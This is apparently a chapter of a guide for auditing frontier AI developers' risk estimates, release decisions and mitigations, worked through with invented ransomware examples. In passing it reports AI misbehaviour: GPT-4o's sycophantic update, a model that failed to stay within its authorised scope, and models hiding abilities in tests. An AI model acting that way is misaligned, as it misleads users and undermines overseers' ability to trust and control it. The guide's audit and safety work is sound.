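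To find this failure, the auditor reads the exact question the analysts asked the experts. Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying those chances gives the correct overall chance as long as an attacker can't pass a step without passing all the earlier ones. They acknowledge that treating each step as simply a success or failure leaves out some connections between steps, such as when an attacker gets in but leaves traces that make later steps harder.

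### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues, a team from SaferAI and other organisations, made one of the few published attempts to extend AI risk estimates from test scores to harm. They broke down the risk in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, for the steps of an attack.

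They first estimated the risk from attackers with little or no help from AI. They then asked how each input to that estimate would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve certain tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they used Monte Carlo simulation to combine the answers into an estimate of the expected economic damage per year.

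In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. None of the four inputs was the main cause of the increase in all seven. A hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks would raise the estimated risk significantly further.

An auditor should check where these numbers came from. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts. In the scenario that both assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

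The two scenarios in which AI seemed to lower the risk show how a range can distort a result. Murray and colleagues partly blame the simulated experts' views that AI tools would get in attackers' way. They also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the baseline. To see why this matters, take the formula that Murray and colleagues use for the average of a quantity:

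average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an attack without AI would most likely cause $2 million in damage, but could cause anywhere from $1 million to $51 million. The average is $10 million. For an attack with AI, an estimator raises the most likely damage to $3 million but narrows the range to between $2 million and $10 million. The average falls to $4 million, even though the estimator thinks a typical attack has become worse. An auditor who compared only the most likely damage in each case would miss the fall in the average.

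Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their models' exact numbers. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and finding where people disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the same method, which is also meant to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control but has been tested most extensively in cybersecurity.

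### Asking other experts

When there is little historical data, analysts rely on expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' estimates. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a paper from 1963. Experts give estimates over several rounds and see anonymous feedback from the group between rounds. Later procedures give more weight to experts who have performed better on questions with known answers.

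In SaferAI's version, each expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. They wrote down their reasons, discussed them in a workshop, and then answered again in private.

The auditor can ask independent experts to estimate the most important inputs. They should see the scenario and the evidence but not the developer's figure, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, where the experts who reviewed the baseline figures saw finished models. If the independent experts' ranges don't include the developer's figure, the auditor should compare the reasoning behind the estimates before deciding which is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right if the experts and the developer relied on the same report.

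The experts' answer sheets are also worth reading, because an average of the nine answers would hide problems with individual ones. In the SaferAI study, one expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline figure. Another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult a task the model could solve. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between disagreement and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were probably too sure of themselves.

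### Reading a trial that found no significant difference

A controlled trial gives more direct evidence than expert opinion, but analysts can misread it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

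The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four participants with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did, which was not a significant difference. An analyst might conclude that the models did not help novices.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made participants somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Participants with language models also got further at 21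 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

If the interval is right, a fivefold or tenfold increase on a typical task was very unlikely for these novices with these models. The analysts should enter the whole interval into their risk model instead of "no effect" or "1.4". They also should not cube 1.42 to account for the three core tasks, which would give 2.9. In the same analysis, the estimated increase for the complete sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

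The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived partway through, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A company that used the trial in late 2026 to show that its newest model is safe would have to explain why a result from mid-2025 still applied.

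### Comparing estimates with outcomes

The trial also tested forecasts of its results. In a companion study, experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models. Both figures were too high, and the large difference they expected did not appear. An auditor can likewise compare a developer's past estimates with what happened. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC 31010, also recommends checking predictions against outcomes.

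The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy for events that either happen or don't. The auditor takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, squares the difference and averages the results over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the company's analysts made these three forecasts before a release:

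| Event in the first month | Forecast | Happened? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a way round the filter | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Reviewers fall more than a day behind | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| A customer reports a data leak | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The average is 0.31, which is worse than the analysts would have scored by saying 50% every time. Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone, but dozens would show whether events that the analysts call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. The auditor can't judge the analysts' accuracy without a dated record of their forecasts, because people tend to remember having been less surprised than they were.

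Comparing estimates with outcomes doesn't work for rare catastrophes. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that if analysts predict a plant will have one accident in a million years, forty years without one are negligible evidence that they were right. Even if the true rate were one in a thousand years, the plant would have a 96% chance of going forty years without an accident. The auditor can still check the same model's forecasts of smaller, more frequent events. If those forecasts are accurate, they give the model some support, though the catastrophe may have different causes.

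### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An estimate of a very small risk has a further weakness, which Ord and colleagues set out as a formula. Analysts calculate the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that their argument is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else also includes the chance that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

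Suppose a developer claims that the risk is one in a million. The auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw and that, if it does, the risk is one in 1,000. The possible flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, which is ten times the claimed risk and brings the total to about 11 in a million.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen. In particle physics, experts estimated the risk that a new accelerator would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion a year. The accelerator had been running for five years when other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival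 so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower.

A flaw could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than claimed, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the claimed risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. For a claimed risk of 10%, the correction hardly matters. The argument therefore has little effect on the ransomware estimate but a large one on claims that a model has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a collider would create a dangerous black hole, although an error in the reasoning was certainly more likely than that.

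An analysis can pass even though any argument might contain a flaw, because a second, independent argument greatly reduces the added risk. If each of two arguments has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the added risk in the example falls from ten in a million to one in ten million. The auditor has to check that the arguments are independent, because two analyses that rely on the same evaluations could both be wrong for the same reason.

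The method's weak point is estimating the risk if the analysis is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part. The auditor can make this estimate more concrete by choosing the most important assumption, such as that the model did not hide its abilities in tests, and asking the analysts to recalculate the risk as if it were false. If they have never done this, a very small risk estimate needs more support.

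### Other common failures

Analysts may give a number that is more precise than the evidence allows, such as 3.47% for the success rate with the model when the range runs from 1.5% to 8%. This causes the most trouble near a limit. Rae and colleagues explain that the error in an estimate has to be smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. In the ransomware case, the company expected 0.5 additional attacks a year to remain after mitigation, and its limit was one. But if there could be 14 additional attacks a year before mitigation, a filter that stops nine in ten would leave 1.4. The company's single figure did not show that the risk could be above its limit.

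Severity estimates often stop at the worst event that people remember. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cause $1 million of damage and one causes $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, nearly all of it from the one extreme case. If the analysts cap the damage at $50 million because no recorded attack has cost more, the average falls to about $1.5 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method may handle such extremes badly, because experts find them hard to estimate by intuition. The auditor should ask why the analysts chose the highest value in a range, and look further if the only reason is that nothing worse has happened yet.

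A short history can also make a risk seem unlikely. If a type of model has been used for three years without a disaster, the formula for a run of failures puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of a disaster at 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). That record alone therefore provides almost no reassurance, and even less if the models changed during that time. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no relevant history. When analysts rate a risk as unlikely, the auditor should ask whether they found evidence against it or only found no record of it happening.

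**Risk matrices** are common in other industries, and a developer may borrow them. A matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". Suppose "low" likelihood means below 10%, "medium" likelihood means 10% to 50%, and "medium" damage means $1 million to $100 million. One risk has a 9% chance of causing $90 million of damage, and another has an 11% chance of causing $2 million. The first is in the lower likelihood category, so the matrix ranks it below the second, even though its expected damage is $8.1 million, about 37 times the second's $220,000.

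The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that ranking errors follow from the mathematics of risk matrices. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The blog Eight to Late (2009), which explains his work, adds that a matrix can be worse than a random ranking when severe harms are less likely than mild ones. AI misuse probably has this pattern, with many small frauds and few catastrophes. The auditor can rank the risks that have numerical estimates by expected harm and compare that order with the matrix. If the matrix has no estimates behind it, two staff members can separately place the same risks in it. Large differences would show that the ratings depend on who assigns them.

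### Whether to use numbers when evidence is thin

Some specialists doubt that numerical estimates are useful in these conditions. Rae and colleagues looked for evidence that quantitative risk assessment works in safety engineering and found very little. They reject the claim that its overall results are accurate enough to support correct decisions. Ziosi and colleagues add that a simple score can end discussion too early, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify.

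*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough expert estimates are unavoidable in any decision, since doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned NASA of danger without large trials to rely on. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish a number, even if it is a guess, and update it as they learn more. Murray and colleagues think a published number helps experts find exactly where they disagree.

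Rae and colleagues believe that quantitative assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, and that assessments in words have many of the same flaws, but they object to relying too heavily on the accuracy of the result. An estimate can therefore be good enough to show which safeguard matters most and still be too rough to show that a risk is just below a limit. The auditor should check which of these purposes the company used its estimate for.

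If the analysts refuse to give a number, the auditor can ask for the lowest and highest values they would find believable, and ask what evidence would narrow the range. An answer like "between one in 50 and one in 10,000, mainly because we don't know how many groups would try" is a poor basis for a release, but it is more useful to the committee than "low".

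## Testing the judgement that a risk is acceptable

After analysts estimate a risk, someone has to decide whether the company can accept it. An auditor can't settle how much danger society should tolerate from an AI model, but can find out which rule the decision-makers applied and whether the evidence they saw met it. The most important check is whether the company set the rule before anyone knew the result, because people can write a rule afterwards to fit almost any result.

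### Reconstructing a release decision

In the ransomware case, the safety committee approved the release on 22 April. The auditor puts the other records in date order (all of them invented):

| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Risk criteria, version 1 | The whole plausible range must be no higher than one additional attack a year |
| 9 April | Analysts' report | After mitigation, a best estimate of 0.5 attacks and a range of 0.1 to 1.4 |
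| 14 April | Risk criteria, version 2, approved by the head of product | Only the best estimate must be no higher than one |
| 16 April | Message from a security engineer to the committee's secretary | Nobody has tested the filter with several agents working together |
| 21 April | Committee papers | The figure of 0.5, without the range or the engineer's objection |
| 22 April | Minutes | "Approved" |

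Under the January rule, the committee should have refused, because the range went up to 1.4. It could approve only because the head of product, who wanted the release, had changed the rule five days after the analysts reported. The auditor should take these dates from the document system's version history, since anyone can type an earlier date at the top of a page. The auditor should also check drafts and messages, because the head of product may have heard the result before 9 April.

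Some late changes are justified, for example if the range is so wide that no useful model could ever pass. The auditor can ask whether the company would have made the same change after a comfortable result. As with a changed pass mark, the auditor can also apply the new rule to earlier decisions. If the new rule would have let through a model that the company refused last year, managers should say whether they now consider that refusal a mistake.

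The committee's papers contained neither the range nor the objection, so its members may have acted reasonably on what they had. The fault would then lie with whoever prepared the papers. The auditor can check access logs to see who opened the papers and when. The auditor can also look for dissent that was left out of the minutes by reading messages and speaking privately with the people who ran the tests.

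The auditor should also ask each committee member separately what result would have led them to refuse the release. If one says two attacks a year, another says ten and a third can't think of an answer, the committee had no common rule. Past refusals are useful evidence, but a committee that has never refused a release may still scrutinise releases properly, because staff may withdraw weak proposals before they reach it. The auditor can look for such withdrawals.

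Decisions to let staff use a model need the same treatment. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about how developers decide to allow this than about how they decide on public releases. If there is no record of the decision, the auditor can find the date on which staff first used the model and ask who allowed it.

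### What each kind of rule lets an auditor check

| Rule | The company accepts a risk if | The auditor can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical tolerance | Its likelihood and severity are below a stated limit | The arithmetic, the range and the date of the limit | Whether the limit is right |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further reduction would not be reasonable | Which further measures staff considered, and why they rejected them | What counts as reasonable |
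| Threshold and mitigation pair | The required mitigation is in place once the model reaches a threshold | Test results, and the strength of the mitigation before release | Whether the pair keeps the risk low enough |
| Marginal risk | The model adds little to a baseline | The baseline, and the total increase over several releases | Which baseline is fair |
| Cost against benefit | Expected benefits exceed expected harm | Who gains, who is harmed and which alternatives staff compared | How to value a death or a lost right |

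Numerical limits are normal in older industries. Besides aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the limit. Frontier AI has no comparable limits, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a current limitation. This fits the low scores SaferAI gave every developer on risk tolerance.

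A limit also needs a clear unit, such as attacks per year for each model or for the whole company. If the ransomware company allows one additional attack a year for each model and has ten models in use, it has accepted ten additional attacks a year. Different risks also add up. Twenty independent risks, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, together have an 18% yearly chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks concentrate on single risks and often leave out how to judge the total, so an auditor should ask whether anyone has calculated the combined risk.

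ALARP requires more than staying under a limit. Suppose mitigation leaves an expected 0.5 attacks a year, each causing $10 million of damage, and a night shift of reviewers would prevent half of them for $1 million a year. The shift would avoid $2.5 million of expected damage a year, so "too expensive" is a poor reason to reject it. If staff never listed further measures, they haven't applied the principle.

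A comparison of costs and benefits can give the wrong answer if it leaves out a better alternative. Suppose a release would bring users $600 million of benefits over the next year and cause $100 million of expected harm. Releasing the model is clearly better than never releasing it. But if a month's delay would cost $50 million of those benefits and allow repairs that cut the harm to $10 million, waiting is better by $40 million. The auditor should also check that staff haven't counted the company's own revenue as a benefit to society. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit comparison poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, which describes many decisions about frontier AI.

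### Pairing a threshold with a mitigation

Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair a measurable sign of risk, such as a test score, with a measurable level of mitigation. If the model shows that sign, the developer must have achieved that level of mitigation, or pause until it has. The developer should use a risk model to explain why the pair keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

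For the ransomware case, the link is a short formula:

additional attacks = groups that try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × (1 − share of attacks stopped)

The formula gives how strong the filter and its reviewers need to be at each level of ability, assuming 200 groups, a 1% success rate without the model and a tolerance of one attack.

| Success rate with the model | Additional attacks before mitigation | Share the company must stop |
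|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1 | 0% |
| 3.5% | 5 | 80% |
| 8% | 14 | 93% |
| 14% | 26 | 96% |

The auditor can also work backwards from the company's risk tolerance to the highest success rate it allows. If the safeguards stop 90% of additional attacks, that rate is 6%. A framework that set the threshold at 10% would let the risk rise to 1.8 additional attacks a year without triggering anything. If the number of groups doubled to 400, the threshold would have to fall to 3.5%.

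A threshold also needs a safety margin. Under the EU Code of Practice, the margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and ways round the mitigations. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often omit it. The ransomware company's best estimate of 3.5% is below the 6% threshold, but its plausible range extends to 8%, so a cautious committee would treat the threshold as crossed.

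According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' published pairs differ in the size of the buffer between test results and thresholds, and in whether the strongest response is to pause development or to delete the model's weights. An auditor therefore can't assume that "threshold not reached" means the same thing at different companies.

### How a marginal-risk rule drifts

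The ransomware company's estimate of five additional attacks compares its model with a world that has only existing tools. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a world with, say, only 2023-level technology a "pre-AI" baseline. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. If another company's model already lets 3% of groups succeed, the marginal risk falls from five attacks to one (200 × 0.5%), and the release is acceptable without a filter. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a risk is judged acceptable, but the review found that developers don't consistently specify which one they use.

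A baseline that moves with each release also lets small increases in risk compound. Suppose a company allows each new model 10% more risk than the last, starting from an expected 0.5 attacks a year. After *n* releases, the allowed risk is 1.1^*n* times the starting risk.

| Release | Risk compared with the start | Additional attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1st | 1.1 | 0.55 |
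| 5th | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| 8th | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| 10th | 2.6 | 1.30 |

Every decision passes, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But the risk exceeds the original tolerance of one attack by the eighth release, and by the tenth it is 2.6 times its starting level. At one release every 110 days, ten releases would take about three years. An auditor can catch this increase by recalculating the whole series against one fixed baseline.

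European transport regulation has a stricter version of the rule. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones, so it allows no increase in risk that could accumulate over successive systems.

### Clauses tied to competitors

The baseline can also be a competitor's model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implicit references to this idea in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks published by October 2025. OpenAI's framework had the most conditions. If another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than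 the other developer.

An auditor can test those conditions. The company should have evidence from its own tests of the competitor's model, since a competitor's announcement may exaggerate what the model can do and leave out some of its safeguards. The company should also have a dated public notice and a comparison of the two sets of safeguards. The word "meaningfully" is harder to test unless somebody defined it in advance.

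Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could argue that its own model was below the threshold because the other model could have led to the same catastrophe.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that safeguards take time and money and may achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The argument is strongest when anyone can download an equally capable model, because stealing the company's own copy would then add little. But Williams and colleagues explain that misuse would stay the same only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. Lowering safeguards also exposes more people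 to accidents, such as bad medical advice, whatever competitors do. Williams and colleagues compare the argument to that of a mine owner whose worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would still hold each of them liable.

### Testing a safety case

A company may justify a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The writers break an overall claim into smaller ones until they can support each one with evidence. For AI, the argument is typically that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety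 cases for particular risks.

The method's best-known failure comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most probable cause was fuel that had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, drawn up over the preceding years, should have revealed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that their work became a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer how many.

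An auditor can look for the same assumption in an AI developer's safety case. Suppose the ransomware company cites the fact that its reviewers closed only three accounts last year as evidence that few people misuse its models. The low number supports that claim only if the reviewers would have caught most misuse. If the company had too few reviewers, it would have closed few accounts even if misuse were common.

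Collman and colleagues identify unsupported claims by adding the missing "we believe". For example, Anthropic's framework of March 2025 described its ASL-2 Standard, a set of safeguards, as appropriate for all its current models, and they inserted "we believe" into that claim. An auditor can do the same throughout a safety case and then ask for the reason behind each belief.

To find counter-evidence that the writers left out, the auditor should list the unfavourable evidence before reading the case, then mark which items the case answers. In the ransomware case, the list would include the two discarded test runs that produced a working program, the engineer's objection and the unclassified entries in the register. Collman and colleagues give a published example of the problem in Anthropic's framework, which called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk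 but left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because they were not well enough understood.

Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and Ziosi and colleagues question whether the method suits a technology that changes as fast as AI. Even an honest safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has identified, so a well-argued one may create a false sense of safety. The auditor's conclusion should cover only the risks and the setting that the case addresses.

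### Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the formal evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

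The two sets of numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The trial with users measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a model could do well by being sycophantic. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably made the model more agreeable.

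OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process didn't treat it as a reason to block a launch. An auditor would probably report a gap in the process's design rather than a breach of the process. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. It also promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. To test that promise, an auditor can find later launches in which testers had doubts and check how OpenAI handled those doubts.

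Anthropic changed the rule itself. In its 2023 policy, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and Collman and colleagues note that a later version dropped this promise. In February 2026, version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that Anthropic wanted to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do for some of their revisions.

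Outsiders can judge the published reasons for the change, but can't tell from them whether a particular model affected its timing. An auditor would need to know which models Anthropic was training in the months before the change, how they performed in tests and whether the old policy would soon have required a pause. An audit of compliance alone would find no violation, because a company that withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't broken it.

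OpenAI has since made two decisions that favoured caution. On 1 September 2026, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, having said in August that it could not rule this out, and it restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It began releasing a version with safeguards two days later, so the rating restricted the release but did not prevent it. Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that a bad result can stop a launch at OpenAI, but an auditor would still want to know whether a written rule required the decision or whether it depended on who made it.

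### Vague words, missing vetoes and approval by default

Stelling and colleagues document how revisions can make a rule harder to apply. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version used "historical rates" for comparison and gave no example. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. The companies' actual practices may not have weakened. To test a word such as "severe" or "substantially", the auditor can give several staff members the same five past results and ask each to classify them alone. If they disagree, the word is too vague to serve as a limit.

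Ten of the 12 developers in the SaferAI study scored at least 50% for describing how they decide on a release, but it is less clear who can block one. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A committee of the board can reverse their decision. That power is useful only if the committee hears about the release in time, particularly when the company publishes a model's weights, which it can't take back. The auditor should find out when anyone last used a veto, and whether that person's pay or promotion depended on the launch.

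Approval by default can occur in any company that uses software to manage sign-offs. The system might mark a release as approved if no reviewer replies within 48 hours, or treat an earlier approval as valid for a new version. The auditor can search for approvals with no named approver, or approvals recorded exactly when a deadline passed. Collman and colleagues report that managers in the petroleum industry must either explicitly sign off a known risk or have a plan to mitigate it. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a missing reply would never count as acceptance.

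### The case for discretion

Strict rules can be wrong, especially when they are new. Karnofsky contrasts AI with nuclear power, where risk assessment covers a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core, and with medicines, which companies test for effects chosen in advance. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could help make biological weapons. Firm evidence may not arrive until such systems exist, when the danger may already be significant. He therefore defends early commitments that are openly provisional. A company that could never change its first threshold might keep a harmless model from users, or release a dangerous one that the threshold didn't cover. The GPT-4o update supports part of his argument, because a committee free to act on the testers' unease could have stopped the update.

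But learning by trial and error depends on being able to undo the errors. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day. It could not have withdrawn a stolen model or one whose weights it had published, and nobody can recall a biological weapon once it has been released. The more permanent the possible harm, the less freedom a company should have to wait for the result before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

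Discretion also doesn't prevent an audit if the company records how it intends to use it. Before the tests begin, the committee could write a note like this invented one:

> We don't yet know what success rate is dangerous. If the measured rate exceeds 3%, the head of security will decide whether to release the model and will publish the reasons. The head of product can't overrule that decision.

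The committee might choose the wrong percentage and change it for the next model. The auditor could still check that the note came before the result, that the head of security made the decision and that the published reasons match the evidence available that day.

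## Testing whether the mitigations work

The committee in the ransomware case accepted a residual risk of half an attack a year because it believed the filter and the reviewers would stop nine in ten attacks. To find out whether they do, the auditor asks five questions about each mitigation and answers them from records and tests. The findings here are invented.

| Question | Records to request | What the auditor finds about the filter |
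|---|---|---|
| Does it answer a named risk? | Risk register, design document | It looks for requests to write malicious code. Theft of the weights has its own entry in the register, but no mitigation |
| Was it in place on the date claimed? | History of the filter's settings | Staff installed it on 22 April, but it flagged nothing until 6 May |
| Does it cover every route to the model? | List of routes, matched to traffic records | It covers the website and the API. Two partner companies and the company's own staff reach the model without it |
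| Does it hold under independent testing? | Test reports, the attacks used, the testers' names | The team that built the filter also tested it, with attacks from its own training data |
| Did anyone re-estimate the residual risk? | Dated estimates | The latest estimate is the one from 9 April |

The old estimate is wrong, because reviewers opened only 35% of flagged conversations in time (420 of 1,200). Suppose the filter flags 90% of attacks, late reviews stop nothing, and reviewers reach attacks as quickly as other flagged conversations. The company then stops 0.9 × 0.35 = 31.5% of the additional attacks. Of the five expected each year, about 3.4 remain, more than three times the tolerance.

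The second question also helps the auditor find mitigations that a company promised but never built. There is some reason to expect these, since SaferAI found that most developers' published frameworks addressed the risk of losing control of a model with research plans instead of safeguards. The auditor should ask for the first log entry that the mitigation produced in the live product.

### Safeguards against misuse

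For filters, refusal training and human review, the auditor requests the version history of the model and the filter, the list of accounts exempt from filtering, the attacks used in tests, and the alert log, including alerts that reviewers dismissed. The auditor first tests coverage by taking a harmless request that should trigger the filter, sending it through every route and from every type of account, and noting where the filter doesn't trigger.

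The next test measures the filter's strength, and the result can depend on which attacks are used. Suppose the filter stops 190 of the 200 attacks on the company's own list, or 95%. An outside team that has never seen the list writes 50 new ones, and the filter stops 30, or 60%. Criminals will also write new attacks, so the second figure is closer to what the company will face. At 60%, two additional attacks a year would remain even if every reviewer were punctual. Auditors have reason to expect this failure because filters are trained on attacks their makers already know, but only a company's test files can confirm it.

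As with a model evaluation, the auditor also checks that the model and filter versions in the test report match those in the release record.

Companies sometimes switch safeguards off for good reasons. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), organisations that test its models' cyber abilities, and some early-access partners, use versions with reduced safeguards because the full safeguards would interfere with measurement or defensive work. Each exemption should have a reason, an owner, an end date and a substitute control. The auditor can then look for unfiltered traffic that doesn't match any approved exemption. Such traffic can arise by accident, and in August 2026 Anthropic was still building controls to prevent its employees from unintentionally running agents with weaker protections than it intended.

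Dismissed alerts are also worth rechecking. When Anthropic checked its model training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An auditor can mix dismissed alerts with confirmed ones, remove the original decisions and ask new reviewers to judge each alert.

### Security of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any filter. The auditor requests the access logs, the rules for outgoing traffic and all exceptions, and a list of every place that holds a copy of the weights and every person and program with access. Outside specialists test the controls by starting with an ordinary employee's account and trying to get a file out of the company. The file is a dummy the size of the weights, so the real ones aren't put at risk. The report records how far the specialists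 got, how long it took and when the security staff noticed.

Anthropic described several relevant measures in August. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (non-expiring) access to systems containing weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual projects. Most teams had met them by early summer.

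These are the company's own statements, and an auditor would still need to check the details. A reduction in accounts could be from 500 to 50 or from 500 to 450. A default block may have dozens of exceptions, and the teams that missed the criteria may look after the most sensitive systems. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies.

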